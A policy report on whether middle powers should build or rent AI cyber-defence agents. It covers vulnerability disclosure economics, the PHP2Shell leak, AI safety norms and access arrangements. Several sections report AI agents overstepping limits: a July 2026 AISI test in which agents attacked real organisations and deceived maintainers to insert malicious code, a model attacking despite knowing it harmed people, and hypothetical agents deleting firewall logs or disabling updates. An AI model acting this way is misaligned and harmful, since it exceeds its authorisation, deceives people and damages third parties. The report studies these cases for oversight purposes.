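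Mauno Pihelgas, who has experimented with defensive agents at the exercise as part of a joint research team, says several computers at the March rehearsal had the same vulnerability. Each agent found it separately, at a slightly different time. He thinks sharing information could have made detection much faster, but gives no figures.

Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have also supported a series of simulations called the CAGE challenges. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* describes one in which five agents defend separate parts of a network. This resembles a federation, but all five work for the same side and don't need to withhold information from one another.

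A team of up to 32 agents from one vendor, Anthropic, did respectably against people in an American student competition in April 2026, finishing seventh of 11, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). None of these exercises tested the hardest parts of the Canadian example, in which agents with different owners must decide what to reveal and whom to believe.

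### Whether a common vendor would solve this

If Canada and Japan bought the same agent, the vendor could give both copies the same data format and a shared identity system. Canada could then send Japan a finding without converting it, and both countries would save the cost of building and testing connections between different agents. This is a large advantage, especially for a country with few engineers.

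It would do less to prevent conflicting changes. In Mediratta and colleagues' test, both agents in each pair used the same model and harness, and they still interfered with each other. The Canadian government would also have to approve the release of its data, and the Japanese company would have to authorise the repair, as before.

In return for compatibility, the vendor would control the format, including which records a customer can export and what happens to old ones after an update. A country that wanted to leave might have to convert years of records and rebuild its links with every ally still using the product. Buyers can reduce this risk by requiring export in STIX and keeping control of their agents' identities. STIX would preserve the threat reports, but probably not everything the agent had learned about the country's networks, so a replacement would have to learn some of that again.

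## Whether national agents help or harm collective security

Even when national agents can exchange findings, each country decides how much work to put in and how much to tell the others. Collective security is a public good, because a country can benefit from its neighbours' defences without contributing. Economists expect countries to supply too little of it, but the size of the shortfall depends on the task. A second agent that finds a known flaw adds almost nothing, while a single country that doesn't patch its networks can endanger the rest.

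### Best shot, weakest link and sum

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three ways individual efforts can combine into a public good. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied them to computer systems and illustrated them with a walled city. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, its safety depends on the best effort, or "best shot". If it has one wall of uneven height, attackers climb over the lowest point, so the city's safety depends on the "weakest link". If the wall's strength depends on all the builders' work together, the city's safety depends on the sum of their efforts.

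Finding a flaw in widely used software is close to best-shot. Once one agent had found the OpenBSD flaw and the maintainers had published a patch, nobody gained anything from finding it again. But a large program has many flaws and different models find different ones, so countries that search different software still add to each other's work.

Keeping networks patched is close to a weakest-link problem. In 2017 the WannaCry worm, a program that copies itself between machines, disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computers worldwide, although Microsoft had already issued a patch. According to Chatham House, it spread until a young researcher found a way to switch it off, which was a best-shot contribution.

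Each threat report adds a little to what everyone knows, so the collective benefit is roughly the sum of the contributions. Threat reporting can still depend heavily on one contributor, as became clear when one agency stopped contributing to the American government's sharing service.

### Why weak patching is worth paying for

In Varian's model, each defender *i* bears a cost *c_i* for each unit of effort *x_i* and gains *v_i* if the system holds. The defender's expected payoff is *P(F)v_i − c_i x_i*, where *P(F)* is the chance that the system holds given the combined effort *F*. When efforts add up, the defender with the most to gain per unit of cost makes all the effort and the others free ride. In the weakest-link case, the defender with the least to gain per unit of cost sets everyone's level of effort, because extra effort by anyone else is wasted.

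In an example with invented figures, country A values a working defence at 20 and country B values it at 5. Each unit of effort costs either country 1, and the chance that the defence holds is 1 − e^(−*F*).

| How efforts combine | Effort if each country decides alone | Chance the defence holds | Effort that is best for both together | Chance it then holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A 3.0, B none | 95% | 3.2 in total | 96% |
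| Weakest link | 1.6 each | 80% | 2.5 each | 92% |

In the weakest-link case, raising both sides' effort from 1.6 to 2.5 increases A's payoff by about 1.5 and reduces B's by about 0.3. If A paid B 0.5 for the extra work, both would be better off. B had made less effort before because the added protection was not worth the extra work. It was not free riding, since A's extra effort does not protect B unless B matches it.

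In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this part of the theory with people playing games for shared benefits. As the theory predicts, free riding was lowest in weakest-link games and highest in best-shot games. If countries behave similarly, weak patching more often reflects low capacity than shirking, so money and engineers should help more than criticism.

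Varian also finds that adding members with different costs makes a system more reliable when efforts add up, but less reliable in the weakest-link case. A larger alliance will therefore tend to have better threat reports, but its worst-patched network will tend to be less secure. Varian proposes a standard of care for weakest-link systems, with penalties only for members that fall below it. In cyber defence, the standard could be an agreed deadline for installing critical patches.

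A national agent that helps hospitals and ministries install patches also benefits the country's allies, but one that searches for flaws in the same popular programs as other agents mostly repeats their work.

### Reporting a flaw or keeping it

A country whose agent finds a zero-day may prefer to keep it for breaking into foreign computers rather than report it to the software's maker. Keeping it leaves the country's own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

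In the United States, several agencies decide together whether to disclose software flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. They weigh the intelligence they could gain by keeping a flaw secret against the risk to people who use the software. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) explain in *Taking Stock* that this risk depends partly on rediscovery, the chance that somebody else will independently find the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely disclose anything from the NSA's stock.

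Britain would face the same choice with Cyber Shield. The NCSC, which is designing it, is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that could use the flaws the red agents find. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required software vendors to report vulnerabilities since September 2026, but it does not require intelligence agencies to report those they find.

### How often others find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery. For the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to a private group's records, from 2002 to 2016, of more than 200 zero-day exploits, which are programs that take advantage of unknown flaws. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the stockpiled flaws in a typical year, 0.87% in a 90-day period, and 40% when Ablon and Bogart treated all 14 years as one period. Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter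 lasted less than about 18 months.

Herr and colleagues instead studied 2,679 serious flaws in four open-source software projects and counted how often two separate parties had reported the same flaw to the project.

| Source of the flaws | Share that others also found |
|---|---|
| RAND's private stockpile, over one year | 5.8% |
| Chrome | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 14.0% |
| Android | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 3.5% (2 of 57) |
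| The four open-source projects together | 12.7% |

The gap between these rates matters for policy. Herr and colleagues calculate that a 6% rediscovery rate would mean other people had also found 17 of the 287 serious flaws recorded in Android in 2016, while their own Android rate would mean 63.

The first version of Herr and colleagues' paper, from July 2017, had higher figures. According to Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), that version put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20% within a year and estimated that flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to a third of zero-days detected in use. Herr and colleagues lowered the rates in October after finding that Google's automatic testing software had produced some of the duplicate reports. They also removed the calculation about the NSA because nobody outside government knew enough about the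 flaws the agency held.

Much of the remaining gap probably exists because the two teams studied different kinds of flaws. RAND studied flaws that skilled attackers had turned into working exploits, mostly for closed-source software. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to open-source projects, many of which may have been easier to find or harder to exploit.

Both methods miss people who find a flaw and tell nobody. If a Russian intelligence agency had found one of the flaws in RAND's stockpile and kept it secret, neither method would have counted the discovery. Governments worry most about finders like these, so they should treat both studies' rates as probably too low for their purposes.

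### How AI changes the case for secrecy

AI increases the number of capable searchers. If six rival teams each had a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw in a year and searched independently, the chance that at least one found it would be 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6%, close to RAND's figure. With 100 such teams, it would be 63%. With six teams but better tools that raised each one's chance to 5%, it would be about 26%. The figures are invented, but they show how a secret that was fairly safe in 2017 could become unsafe without anyone leaking it.

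The searchers may also find many of the same flaws because they use similar models. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, 86% of the confirmed flaws were found by more than one combination of model and agent software. This figure isn't comparable with the 2017 rates, because the test had every combination search the same program. But it suggests that a government can't expect to keep a flaw to itself if several others search the same code with good agents.

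Attackers were using more zero-days even before the latest AI models. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) quotes data from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In that data, a majority of the most exploited flaws in 2023 began as zero-days, up from under half in 2022.

CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites an estimate from Google's 2026 report that attackers start exploiting a flaw on average seven days before it is patched. In 2018 they took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw. A few flaws that attackers exploited secretly for a long time could pull the 2026 average down, so it doesn't mean that most flaws are exploited before they are patched.

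There is still a case for keeping flaws secret. Ablon and Bogart note that if software contains many flaws, fixing one gives users little protection, because an attacker can find another. The flaws AI has recently found suggest that many programs do contain that many. CERT-EU replies that each repair permanently closes one way in, and expects the current surge in discoveries to make software safer in the end.

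The same abundance also weakens the spies' case for secrecy, because an agency with a good agent can find another flaw to replace one it discloses. Disclosure therefore looks better than it did in 2017 for software that a country's own hospitals and banks use, since keeping a flaw secret is riskier and the agency loses less by disclosing it. The balance has probably shifted less for obscure software used mainly by an adversary, because fewer people search it for flaws and fewer friendly users need the patch.

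### The PHP leak of October 2026

The two critical PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell show how secrecy can stop protecting a flaw before a fix is ready. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several PHP bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) gives a less flattering account from the PHP Foundation, which supports the language. The foundation said it had found one of the flaws in 2024 and then stalled for months. In 2026 a security team called Calif used AI to develop working exploits and told the foundation.

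The foundation planned to publish the details and the patches together on 21 October. A day earlier, a user on the Hacker News forum posted the flaws' reference numbers and said the flaws could let attackers take over servers. The user also wrote that they affected versions as old as PHP 5, according to Poireault (2026) in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user had not known the information was secret.

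The NCSC and CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, issued emergency advisories telling organisations to prepare. CERT-EU advised organisations that could not patch immediately to consider taking their internet-facing applications offline. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the cybersecurity industry overreacted to these and other flaws that AI had found.

The leak may have done less harm than its timing suggests. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, three days before the forum post. Those attackers may have found the flaws themselves or heard about them from someone else. Mass activity began only after the patches came out. According to CERT-EU, patches can help attackers because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to identify the flaw, then use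 AI to help write the exploit.

After a patch comes out, safety depends on how quickly operators install it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to check that it had worked. The PHP team released fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5, but Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions. Those servers may have needed a larger upgrade. A national agent with good records of government servers could have answered the operators' questions much faster, probably without a frontier model.

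Whittaker says the world largely avoided a wave of mass hacks. This could be because people patched quickly or because the flaws were hard to exploit in practice, so the outcome doesn't show whether the response was excessive.

The case also shows the risk of secrecy. If an intelligence agency had learned to exploit the flaws in 2024 and kept them secret, its own country's websites would have stayed exposed for two years, until Calif found a way to exploit them too. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more disclosures involving several parties as people use AI tools to examine the same basic software. More people will then know about each flaw before its patch is ready, and any of them could leak it.

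### Sharing the burden or repeating the work

CERT-EU is a good example for supporters of national agents. It began building its own testing system from publicly available models before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The system's agents specialise in different kinds of weakness and add their findings to a shared knowledge base. When the system confirms a flaw, it writes a patch and can submit it for review. CERT-EU says it consistently found real flaws in production-grade software and reported them all to the maintainers, but it gives no totals.

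A national agent is most useful on software that few outsiders examine. American vendors have little reason to search a program that only Finnish hospitals use, so a Finnish agent would not repeat anyone's work. National agents can also provide redundancy, as long as their models don't miss the same flaws.

When several national agents search the same popular software, the extra work falls mainly on its maintainers. In January 2026 the maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their scheme for paying people who report flaws. In April HackerOne, the largest platform for such schemes, stopped taking new reports for its open-source programme because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed the people who check and fix flaws. Many of these reports were poor rather than duplicated, but 20 national agents searching PHP separately could send its small team 20 versions of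 the same good report. Countries could spare maintainers much of this work by dividing the software between them and sending a tested patch with each report.

Critics also fear that national agents will create new offensive tools, because a red agent that proves a flaw is exploitable has in effect built part of an attack. These tools would probably add little to what hostile states can already do, since CERT-EU used only public models and skills that any well-resourced adversary has. Ablon and Bogart also concluded in 2017 that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

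Theft is a more serious danger. Herr and colleagues recall that a group called the Shadow Brokers released stolen NSA tools, and that one of the software flaws the NSA held made WannaCry possible. If ten more countries each kept a stock of unreported flaws, thieves would have ten more targets. A national agent that reports the flaws it finds poses much less of this risk.

Allies may also mistrust one another because they can see the flaws a country reports but not the ones it keeps secret. Renting agents from an American vendor would not remove this suspicion, because a government can keep a flaw secret as easily with a rented model as with its own. The NSA also had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing.

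Varian's model of attack and defence gives another reason to fund repair. In the model, the attacker gives up if defence is cheap relative to what the defender could lose and attack is expensive relative to what the attacker could gain. If AI cut both sides' costs by the same proportion, it would not change who wins. But defenders also have to check and repair what their agents find, so their costs may fall more slowly unless governments make checking and repair cheaper too.

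### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies warned that advanced AI would probably increase cyber risk for governments and businesses over the following months. Their advice, as summarised in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), is to expose fewer systems, patch faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten control over who can log in, and prepare for incidents.

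These basic measures all help the weakest link, and none requires a country to train a model. The agencies expected AI mostly to intensify existing kinds of attack, which supports putting the basics first.

The warning came ten days after Washington barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The United States was telling its four closest intelligence partners to prepare for AI attacks while its export control kept them from using two of the best defensive tools. Its agencies could still share warnings and advice, so cooperation on threat reporting continued after the partners lost access to the models.

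### States outside every circle of access

Many countries are not in the Five Eyes, the EU or Project Glasswing. Chatham House warned in June that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for cybersecurity, and that officials without access lacked the data, tools and contacts to prepare for a crisis.

These countries still benefit from other people's discoveries. When Mozilla released its Firefox fixes, a user in Nairobi could install them as easily as one in New York. A country without access to Mythos can also build a system like CERT-EU's from public models, or download an open-weight model that is some months behind.

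But attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, so countries that are slow to install it can end up worse off than before. As AI finds more flaws in popular software, these countries will have more patches to install and less time to install them. They also get little help with local software that nobody abroad examines. Access to a frontier model would help with the local software, but to keep up with the patches, these countries need engineers, good records of their systems and early warnings.

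Like country A in the example, richer countries have a selfish reason to provide that help, because worms and stolen accounts cross borders. Chatham House notes that an existing network for sharing information about AI risks includes Kenya as well as Britain, Japan and the EU. It wants this network to support cross-border response teams, although the members did not design it for political action. It also suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as places where governments could talk privately during a crisis. A country outside every alliance could ask for help in such talks, but it would still need people at home who could act on the answer.

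## What national agents do to AI safety norms

Countries that rely on each other's software patches also rely on each other to use AI cautiously. By 2026, the leading AI developers and several governments had broadly accepted five norms, most of them voluntary. Developers should test a model before releasing it, limit its most dangerous abilities to vetted users, and protect its weights (its trained parameters) from theft. Anyone running an agent should report serious incidents and require human approval for consequential actions. If more countries built their own agents, these norms would be harder to enforce, but more governments would have a say in them.

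No middle power has yet run its own defensive agents across a whole country, so the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from tests, official guidance, and disputes between governments and vendors.

### Testing before release

National builders are most likely to weaken this norm by rushing. A government whose model already trails the frontier falls further behind while it tests, and ministers who have promised the public a working defence might cut a two-month test to two weeks.

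Good tests are also hard to design. UK AISI describes tests for misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its operators' intentions, as "still nascent". They have to establish whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, which is harder than finding out what it can do.

A government that builds agents may end up testing its own work. AISI belongs to Britain's science department, which published the Cyber Shield plan with the NCSC. AISI's staff might test Cyber Shield rigorously, but they would be judging their own department's project. A Canadian or Japanese institute would not have this conflict, so the norm could become stronger if more countries had competent testers and let them examine one another's agents.

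Testing before release still misses problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic held a 24-hour review before using Mythos Preview more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only during later, monitored use. The institute wants developers to rely more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. A vendor has an advantage here because it can learn from many customers, while a national operator sees only its own networks unless other operators publish what goes wrong on theirs.

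### The July 2026 incident at the AI Security Institute

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in a British government cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent deceived people while trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

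AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It admits that it should have reconsidered the internet access sooner as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, but its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Mistakes in the instructions had made the task look impossible in some runs, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

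AISI is one of the world's most experienced public testers of AI, so a newer agency should not expect to do better. AISI stresses that the conditions were unlike ordinary commercial use, but they were fairly similar to those of a national red agent, which would also need relaxed safeguards, access to live systems and difficult tasks. AISI can't say how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, so 10 in 122 is not a forecast for Cyber Shield.

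Changing the model may not solve the problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though it was most pronounced in Mythos 5. A country that trained its own model would therefore have to check for the same fault.

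### What disclosure added

AISI published its account of the incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it. It had first told GitHub, where the agents had been active, and it contacted other affected parties. It also planned an outside review by METR. On 23 October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which describes extensive work on containment and monitoring since July. Anthropic published a separate analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the same day. Other testers could learn from both without making the same mistake themselves.

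Disclosure can also be the only way victims find out. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes earlier incidents in which Anthropic's models got into three organisations' systems during tests. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic later counted four incidents, all in tests that one outside partner had built and misconfigured, and found no others as serious when it searched past test records.

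The Record reported that these incidents raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. A defence ministry or intelligence agency would have more reason than AISI to keep an incident secret, since a public report could reveal which networks its agents were on and what they could do. If most national agents ran on classified systems, other countries might not hear about most of their failures, much as they don't hear about the software flaws that spy agencies keep for their own use. Civilian agencies could make incident reporting more common, as AISI did, but they would need permission to publish.

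### Human approval and the Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, CISA, America's civilian cyber agency, released joint guidance on AI agents, together with the NSA and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand (CISA, 2026). In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems.

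Two of their invented examples could easily happen to a blue agent. In one, an organisation lets an agent write to almost any file so that it can install patches. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both, deleting the evidence. In the other, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates because they require restarts.

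The agencies' main remedies are:

- Give each agent only the access its task requires, and check that permission again at every request.
- Let the people who design or run the system decide which actions need human approval, rather than leaving this to the agent.
- Require approval before actions where mistakes are costly, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records.
- Start with simple tasks and increase the agent's independence in stages.

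Osborne Clarke's *UK Regulatory Outlook May 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that a human remains accountable for what an agent does.

The NCSC helped write this advice in May and published its Cyber Shield plan in July. Cyber Shield's agents would change live systems in hospitals and power companies, which is risky and sensitive work. The plan is compatible with the advice if the NCSC treats autonomous repair as a research aim and waits for testing methods and standards to mature, as the advice recommends. But the NCSC's head expects AI attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, and a government that fears an imminent attack will be tempted to skip human approval because it takes time.

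The guidance isn't binding, but the five governments could strengthen the norm by all writing the approval rules into their contracts. A vendor would then have a good commercial reason to build those rules into its product. One middle power acting alone would have less influence.

### Military and security uses that the EU AI Act excludes

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for many AI systems but exempts some of those most relevant to national cyber defence. Article 2(3), reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to both public and private bodies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*. A later part of that recital, reprinted by the German data protection firm DATUREX, is about systems with both civilian and security uses.

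| Use of a defensive agent | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A defence ministry runs it only on military networks | No |
| A private contractor runs it only for national security | No |
| An intelligence agency uses a civilian product for national security | Not to that use |
| A supplier sells it for both military and civilian networks | Yes, but security services may still use it for excluded purposes |
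| A hospital runs it to protect patient records | Yes |

The Act's duties depend on a system's risk, so even a system within its scope may face few of them. Britain has left the EU, so the exclusion would matter more to a French or German version of Cyber Shield.

Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, argues that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice, and that EU courts might narrow the Act's national security exclusion. A national programme to protect hospitals from foreign hackers could plausibly count as either. Its managers would have an incentive to classify all of it as national security, which would exempt it from the Act.

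The exclusion also leaves disputes about military use without a regulator to settle them. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute in the United States, where Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them "for all lawful purposes". In August a judge struck down the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, calling it retaliation. Constantin notes that an AI company in the same position in Europe could rely only on its contract, because the AI Act gives regulators no role.

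A government that trains its own model doesn't face a vendor's refusals. That removes one restraint on military use, though the American case suggests the restraint is weak. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

### How testing earned Britain early access

Britain's government set up AISI in November 2023, and AISI's skill at testing soon became a source of influence. Companies get an expert outside assessment of their models, and the government learns what those models can do before most other countries can use them. For example, AISI tested an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 as part of its continuing work with Anthropic. AISI says being a trusted testing partner also lets it switch off safeguards that ordinary customers can't.

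This arrangement became less secure in September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing. Anthropic said that only certain American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to expand access. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, adds that AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model the same week, so it had not lost access to every company.

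On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model for testing. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before AISI saw them.

AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its November launch, so the relationship survived. AISI's expertise gives companies a reason to share their models, but the US government can still ask them to wait.

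### Grimm's proposal for other European governments

Simon Grimm, in *Getting frontier access*, thinks AI security institutes should obtain frontier models for the rest of their governments too. These institutes already deal with AI companies and, if well run, employ people who understand the models. They could build long-term relationships with the companies and then arrange access for armed forces and security agencies.

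Grimm takes AISI as the model for Germany, which announced its own institute on 8 June. AISI can hire foreigners and pay more than most of the British government. The EU's AI Office has some excellent staff, but its rigid pay scales and months-long recruitment make it hard to attract more.

Grimm proposes that governments buy from several companies for ordinary public services. National security agencies would instead use "air-gapped" computing centres on their own soil, with no connection to outside networks. These centres would run the same models as the US government, with updates perhaps two weeks after release. Grimm compares this to Trident, the American missile that Britain controls but relies on the United States to maintain.

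An isolated copy in Germany would probably have kept running during the June cut-off, which began three days after Grimm wrote. But an American company would first have to send its model's weights abroad, which the US government might forbid, and the copy would still go out of date in a long dispute.

The proposal could also compromise the institutes' independence as testers. AISI published its account of Mythos 5's misconduct in August, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement in September. No public evidence connects the two events, and Anthropic cooperated with the investigation. But a German institute that supplied the German army with Anthropic's models would have more to lose by publishing bad results about them. A separate purchasing office would reduce this conflict of interest.

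### More copies of dangerous models

Grimm's isolated centres would also give thieves more places to steal frontier weights from. Anyone who obtained a copy could run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring, and the developer could not take it back. Cutting a centre off from outside networks prevents most remote theft, but staff and equipment suppliers could still take a copy. The same risk would apply to a frontier model that several countries trained together.

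A government's modified version of an open-weight model could be worth stealing, even though anyone can download the original. If a national red team restored the exploit-writing ability that Moonshot had reduced in Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would have to guard the resulting, more dangerous model and decide who else could use it.

Having more countries build models could still improve the rules on restricted access, which vendors and Washington now set. A group of middle powers with a capable model could publish its criteria for access, allow appeals and require every partner to meet the same standard for protecting the model's weights. Other suppliers might then have to explain why their own rules were less open. This would work only if the model were good enough for other countries to want it.

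### Gaps in company assurances

Countries that rely entirely on vendors also rely on the vendors' own accounts of the risks. Outside reviewers have found some of these accounts incomplete. In August Anthropic reported a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) judged this probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

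A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the risks of using AI to speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR private material. It also had the right to veto the first review, though it removed nothing, and to redact non-public information from the second. The EU can demand some information from developers under the AI Act, but most middle powers have to accept what companies choose to share. The US government's classified, formally voluntary tests don't let them see the evidence either.

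Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised safety claims that outsiders can clearly confirm or disprove, and that a good score may only mean that training taught a model to do well on the test. A national laboratory would face the same problems, so owning the model would give a government more access to evidence, but the evidence wouldn't necessarily be better.

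### What the international network of institutes can do

Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. The network could help its ten members' testers check claims in comparable ways. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name. Britain became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

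The network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), was ready in July. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers choosing tests, using comparable settings and scoring, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping proper records. If institutes in Tokyo and London both follow the guidance, a government choosing a model for its harness can compare their results more easily.

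The members plan to turn next to agents, where defensive programmes most need help. Singapore's institute has written about testing whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. A vendor can test its model before selling it, but a country that puts the model into its own harness has to test the combination. Canada's institute has argued for publishing as much as possible about tests while withholding sensitive cyber material. This approach might let a security agency share its methods without revealing its weaknesses.

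The network can't make a company submit a model or a government report an incident. Its members also have competing interests. NIST, which houses the American institute, says it will use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for good measurement (NIST, 2026). A Japanese tester could apply the network's methods to Cyber Shield only if the British government granted access.

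## Arrangements between building and buying

Governments already share model testing while keeping their own agents, and they can divide up other parts of a defence system. A country can own its harness and rent the model, keep a weaker model in reserve, run a foreign model on domestic servers, or buy or train a model with other countries. None of these arrangements covers every kind of interruption, so most countries would need a combination.

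### A harness that can switch models

In RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, Aybars Tuncdogan proposes a British-controlled platform that could run on several language models. It would send less sensitive work to the best proprietary model and use a locally run model for classified code. If a vendor became unreliable, Britain could move the work to another vendor or to its own computers.

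Tuncdogan suggests that such a platform could also divide information between vendors so that none saw a whole system. That would protect secrets, but a model given only part of the code may miss how minor flaws combine. Sorting work by sensitivity is also risky, because a department that mislabels a secret file and sends it to a foreign company can't get it back.

Switching models also takes preparation. Mozilla found it trivial, but its agents were looking for bugs in a browser. An agent that can disconnect hospital servers needs to be retested whenever its model changes, because a new model may respond differently to the same instruction. A government should run those tests before it needs to switch.

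Chatham House warns that dependence on one vendor can build up unnoticed through its interfaces, its data formats and staff who know only its products. It recommends procurement rules that require systems from different vendors to work together. Tuncdogan suggests that, where possible, organisations run sovereign and proprietary tools side by side and tell the NCSC or AISI which kinds of flaw the sovereign tools missed. The government could then direct its spending to the most important gaps.

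There is some evidence that a good harness can make up for a weaker model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), thinks existing models can produce results comparable to those of frontier models when skilled specialists use them, though it cites a security company for this. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes Niels Provos's demonstration that the right harness makes frontier-level cyber abilities attainable.

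### An open-weight model in reserve

A country can easily download a fallback model, but it also needs enough chips to run that model for every agent the vendor's model normally serves. Those chips are expensive to leave idle. In ordinary times, the country could use them to run the fallback on routine work, which would also test it every day. In an emergency, it would pause the routine work and give the chips to the most important agents.

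Experts disagree about how far to trust this arrangement. Brookings recommends keeping open-weight models in reserve for times when access to proprietary ones is restricted. Leicht objects in *Import Imperatives* that open models are usually a generation behind and that China may stop releasing them once other countries depend on them. The worry about China is realistic, since Reuters reported in August (via The Jerusalem Post) that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to some leading Chinese models.

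A Chinese ban would leave existing copies of open-weight models working, though they would go out of date. In July, ENISA expected open-weight models to reach frontier ability within 9 to 12 months. That estimate now looks too long, because Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 on some tests after four or five months.

Leicht suggests that European allies share a reserve supplier, such as Mistral, whose models are good but not the best. Its home governments could inspect its work and ask for changes, which they can't do with a Chinese developer. But its customers would pay for a model that is probably weaker than the free ones. Leicht also warns governments against protecting such a company by requiring public bodies to use its products. Leicht thinks a failing national champion can absorb money for years because ministers don't want to admit the mistake.

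### Foreign models at home, and what a contract can promise

A vendor can run its model in a data centre inside the customer's country. This may secure computing capacity, but the vendor can still switch the model off remotely, and American law still applies to it. An isolated copy of the model, like the one Simon Grimm proposed for Germany, would be much harder to switch off but would need the US government's permission.

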